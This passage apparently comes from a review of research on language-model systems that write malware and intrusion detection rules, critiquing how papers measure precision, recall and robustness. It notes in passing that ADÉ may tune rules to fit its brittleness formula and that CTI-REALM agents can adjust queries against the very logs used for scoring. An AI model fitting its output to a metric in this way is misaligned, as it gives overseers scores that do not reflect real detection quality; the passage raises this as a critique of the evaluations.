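
The second is the cost of getting a rule with valid syntax, which was between $1.51 and $5.13. The third is a robustness score, meant to estimate how easily an attacker could get around the rule.

The table shows the hits for five of the 11 rules in the results and the totals for all 11. The totals may count some emails more than once.

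| Target of the rule | Human rule: malicious, benign hits | ADÉ's rule: malicious, benign hits |
|---|---|---|
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557, 1 | 35, 0 |
| Scam phone numbers in PDF files | 756, 9 | 31, 0 |
| Fake voicemail notices | 304, 40 | 6, 0 |
| Scripts inside image files in attached emails | 276, 0 | 239, 0 |
| Fake messages from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | 33, 2 | 116, 16 |
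| All 11 rules | 3,345, 66 | 740, 16 |

ADÉ's rules and the human-written rules both had a precision of about 98%, but ADÉ's found only 22% as many malicious emails. This total exaggerates the usual gap because a few very broad human rules dominate it. ADÉ's rules found at least 70% as many malicious emails as the human ones in six of the 11 cases, and less than 5% as many in three. ADÉ's Coinbase rule was the only one that found clearly more than the human version, and it also produced all of ADÉ's false alarms.

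Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. ADÉ worked from a single email, while the human engineers had a large collection and wanted to catch a whole type of behaviour. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model writes worse rules than a person would with the same evidence. When a capable agent wrote rules from one example and checked them on real email, the rules were precise and often too narrow, as the older research on signatures would suggest.

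The accuracy score only partly reflects this. ADÉ's voicemail rule scored 0.917 and the human rule 0.826, even though ADÉ's caught six malicious emails and the human rule caught 304. The score leaves out recall because the researchers consider missed attacks too hard to count. In this experiment, though, they could have used the human rule's hits as a rough minimum for what a good replacement should find.

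The robustness score has a worse problem, because it is calculated from the rule's text without testing the rule against any attack. A program counts features classed as fragile, such as exact matches on web domains or file fingerprints, and weighs them against features classed as sturdy, such as the sender's history. It turns the result into a brittleness score from 0 to 100, where lower is better. ADÉ's rules averaged 69.1 and the human rules 68.8, and the researchers conclude that the two sets are comparable.

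ADÉ's voicemail rule scored as slightly less brittle than the human one, 68.9 against 71.7, even though it missed nearly everything the human rule caught. A rule can use all the recommended kinds of feature and still require a combination that few other attacks share. ADÉ also receives feedback on brittleness while it writes, so a good score may only mean that it has adjusted the rule to fit the formula. Bertiger and colleagues plan to test the rules on automatically altered attacks, which would measure robustness directly.

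The researchers withheld the human rule but left related ones in ADÉ's reference material, so "held out" also has a limited meaning here. They don't specify whether the past email that ADÉ searched was separate from the test email. They list 18 withheld rules but give results for only 11, without explaining why the other seven are missing. The 98% precision probably wouldn't carry over to an ordinary inbox, because people are more likely to submit an email for analysis when it looks suspicious.

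### When the writer has already seen the test

Some much-cited results come from tests that only appear to use new attacks. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents RuleLLM, which writes rules to find malware among the free software packages that Python programmers download. It writes both YARA rules and rules for Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for patterns. The system groups similar pieces of malicious code and shows the model several from a group. The model writes a rule, then reviews it and merges it with others. If the rule doesn't compile, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.

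RuleLLM used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 763 rules from 1,633 malicious packages. The paper reports 91.8% recall and 85.2% precision. The recall was measured on the same malicious packages the rules were written from, so it mostly shows how well the rules fit those packages.

The rules' precision, the share of flagged packages that were malicious, was as high as 85.2% because the test included only 500 legitimate packages, less than a third of the number of malicious ones. A recall of 91.8% means the rules flagged about 1,499 malicious packages, so at that precision they must also have flagged about 260 legitimate ones. That is a false positive rate of 52%, which agrees with the paper's reported accuracy of 81.4%. If one package in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than two alerts in 1,000 would be correct. The legitimate packages were among the most popular Python packages, so a programmer would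 have met these false alarms immediately.

Of the 763 rules, 127 didn't match any malicious package, not even the ones they were written from. RuleLLM's loop tests whether a rule compiles but never runs it, so it couldn't catch these rules or the noisy ones.

The rule writer can also see the test material in *CTI-REALM*, a benchmark that Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) built at Microsoft. They chose attacks from 37 published threat reports and detection references, carried them out on real machines and cloud services, and recorded the logs. In each of 50 tasks, an agent receives a short description of what to detect. It can read threat reports, look up existing Sigma rules and search the logs. It then submits a Sigma rule and a working query for the log system.

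The benchmark's attacks come from outside the model, which is a strength. But the agent can search the same logs that the benchmark uses to score its query, and it can adjust the query until the results look right. A high score therefore doesn't show that the query would find the next version of the attack.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 model configurations, at 0.637 out of 1. The detection itself is worth up to 0.65, and Claude scored 0.372 on it. The other 0.35 is for intermediate steps, such as choosing the right report. The average score across all models was 0.585 on Linux computers and 0.282 on cloud services, where every task involved a multi-stage attack across different logs. Stronger models have come out since, so scores would probably be higher now.

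Part of the detection score also comes from a model judge, GPT-5-Mini, which rates the Sigma rule's syntax and how precisely the rule targets the behaviour. The benchmark runs the query but not the Sigma rule. The researchers report that security experts who reviewed a sample of the ratings agreed with the judge.

The agents seem to have got most of what they needed from the task description and the logs. When Chakraborty and colleagues took the threat reports away from five models, the quality of the detections fell by no more than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by only 0.01 for the top model. Total scores fell by 0.08 to 0.15, and the researchers concluded that the reports are essential for good rules. But most of that loss was automatic, because an agent without reports can't earn the points for finding one.

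Other researchers use "held-out" for rules that a model didn't see in training. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) trained small models on public Sigma rules and kept some rules back for testing, taking care that no test rule appeared in the training data in another form. But each test prompt contained the missing rule's condition, its field names and some of its values, so the model had to rebuild a rule from its parts. A model scored the rebuilt rules, and nobody ran them on logs. The best of these trained models scored 8.17 out of 10, slightly above the 7.88 of the strongest general-purpose model. More usefully, the study found that several models wrote valid rules with weak detection logic.

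### Where the changed attacks come from

Testing whether a rule catches variants of an attack requires a supply of variants. Variants from real attackers or other researchers can include changes that the model didn't account for when it wrote the rule.

In RuleLLM's second experiment, Zhang and colleagues sorted real malicious packages into groups with similar code, wrote YARA rules from two packages in each group, and ran those rules on the rest. The rules detected 90.3% of the remaining packages. The average detection rate across groups was higher, at 96.6%, so the larger groups must have been harder to cover.

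This is better evidence than RuleLLM's main result, because malware authors made the variants and the model hadn't seen them. But Zhang and colleagues made the test easier by keeping only groups whose members were very similar. A package that an attacker had rewritten thoroughly would have fallen into another group or been dropped. In RuleAutoPilot's test on malware from the same family, where the samples didn't have to be so similar, the model's rules had a recall of only 57%. Zhang and colleagues also give no false positive rate for the rules in the variant experiment.

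Li and colleagues evaluated GRIDAI with recorded attacks from a cyber-defence exercise, so the attack variants also came from outside the model. They used 75 of the attacks to write and repair rules and another 216 to test them. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GRIDAI detected 206 of the 216 (95.4%) and raised no alerts on more than 18,000 harmless samples from the same exercise.

Rules from three older generators that don't use language models detected only 7, 23 and 43 of the attacks. The generators had at most four samples of each type to learn from, close to the number at which Polygraph's signatures failed. A language model's general knowledge seems to help when samples are scarce.

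But Li and colleagues selected the attacks by running Emerging Threats rules on the exercise traffic and keeping what matched. This left out any attack the human experts' rules missed, as in RuleAutoPilot's evaluation, so GRIDAI's 95.4% measures how closely it can reproduce existing coverage.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version of GRIDAI | Attacks detected, of 216 | Rules written | Harmless samples flagged |
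|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 206 | 27 | 0% |
| No repair of old rules | 204 | 73 | 1.4% |
| No checks in the engine | 156 | 43 | 0.1% |
| No stored example of the old attack | 187 | 47 | 0.9% |

Repairing old rules for new variants only slightly increased the number of attacks GRIDAI detected, because without repair it wrote a new rule for every sample. Repair did reduce the number of rules from 73 to 27 and the number of false alarms from about 250 to zero. The engine checks mattered most for detection, and without them GRIDAI detected 50 fewer attacks.

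The stored examples matter because a model may wrongly decide that a new attack is a variant of an old one. GRIDAI then tries to revise the old rule to cover both attacks, and this mistaken revision is more likely to fail because the rule must still match the stored example. Without this requirement, the share of decisions to repair a rule that were correct fell from 96.9% to 68.8%.

*Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes ARMS, a system that tries to prepare for variants before they arrive, whereas GRIDAI responds only afterwards. ARMS takes an existing Sigma rule and writes new rules for other techniques that an attacker could use to reach the same goal. A program finds these techniques in public catalogues by looking for ones that are close together in the catalogue, have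 similar descriptions or need the same conditions. A model then removes those that don't apply to the organisation's computers, such as an Apple technique in a company that uses only Windows.

ARMS takes a real command from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small simulated attacks, and gives it to the model as the basis for the new rule, instead of having the model generate the alternatives itself. The variants come from outside the model, but they are in its input when it writes the rules.

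ARMS produced between 168 and 179 new rules from 50 public ones, depending on the model. A security practitioner and a model judge assessed whether each new rule kept the purpose of the original and fitted the new technique. They accepted between 88.8% and 95.9% of ARMS's rules. ChatGPT without the rest of the system produced only 51 acceptable rules out of 93, and 32 of the 93 were copies of the original.

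For a smaller number of rules, the researchers ran simulated attacks on a Windows machine. Between 49 and 55 of ARMS's rules applied to that machine, and at least 94.1% of them detected the attack. The paper doesn't explain how far the simulated commands differed from the ones the model used to write the rules, so the test may have only replayed the source sample. According to the abstract, about 92% of the new rules still detect the behaviour when the technique changes, but that number matches the reviewers' ratings for one of the models, not the share of rules that fired.

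ARMS produces three or four more rules from each one, and Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues report no test of them on harmless activity. Many of the techniques these rules cover use ordinary administration tools, so a company could gain coverage of techniques it had ignored but also several new sources of false alarms. The published results don't show whether the added coverage would be worth the false alarms.

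*Building Scalable Detection-as-Code Pipelines with Agentic Validation and Refinement* (Opel, 2025), a study for the security training organisation SANS, also takes its attacks from Atomic Red Team. Its pipeline uses language models to convert a rule's logic, analyse possible variants and carry out the simulated attacks. It then runs the queries in Splunk and counts the attacks they find and miss. The commands come from outside the model and Splunk does the matching, so the result doesn't rest on the model's own judgement of whether a query works. But the model still analyses the variants, so any it overlooks may never be tested. These counts also leave out false alarms.

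The only test that applied a fixed list of changes from outside work used Encore's rules. Shoaib and colleagues adapted 11 types of change from research by Uetz and colleagues and from SPECTRA, which some of the same team had built. They applied each type to the exploits for ten web vulnerabilities, and Encore's rules detected 105 of the 110 variants. None of the changes altered which page the attacker requested, so request rules had a good chance of still matching. The exploit's text could change, which made detection harder for the payload rules, and they matched 72 of 77 variants.

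For eight of the vulnerabilities, the researchers also collected eight more public exploits each, all by different authors, and had Encore write rules from every one. The rules from 59 of the 64 exploits detected the recorded attack, so Encore's success didn't depend much on which exploit it used. The same two tests would work equally well on model-written rules, but the researchers didn't run them on the rules from Claude or GPT-6 Astra.
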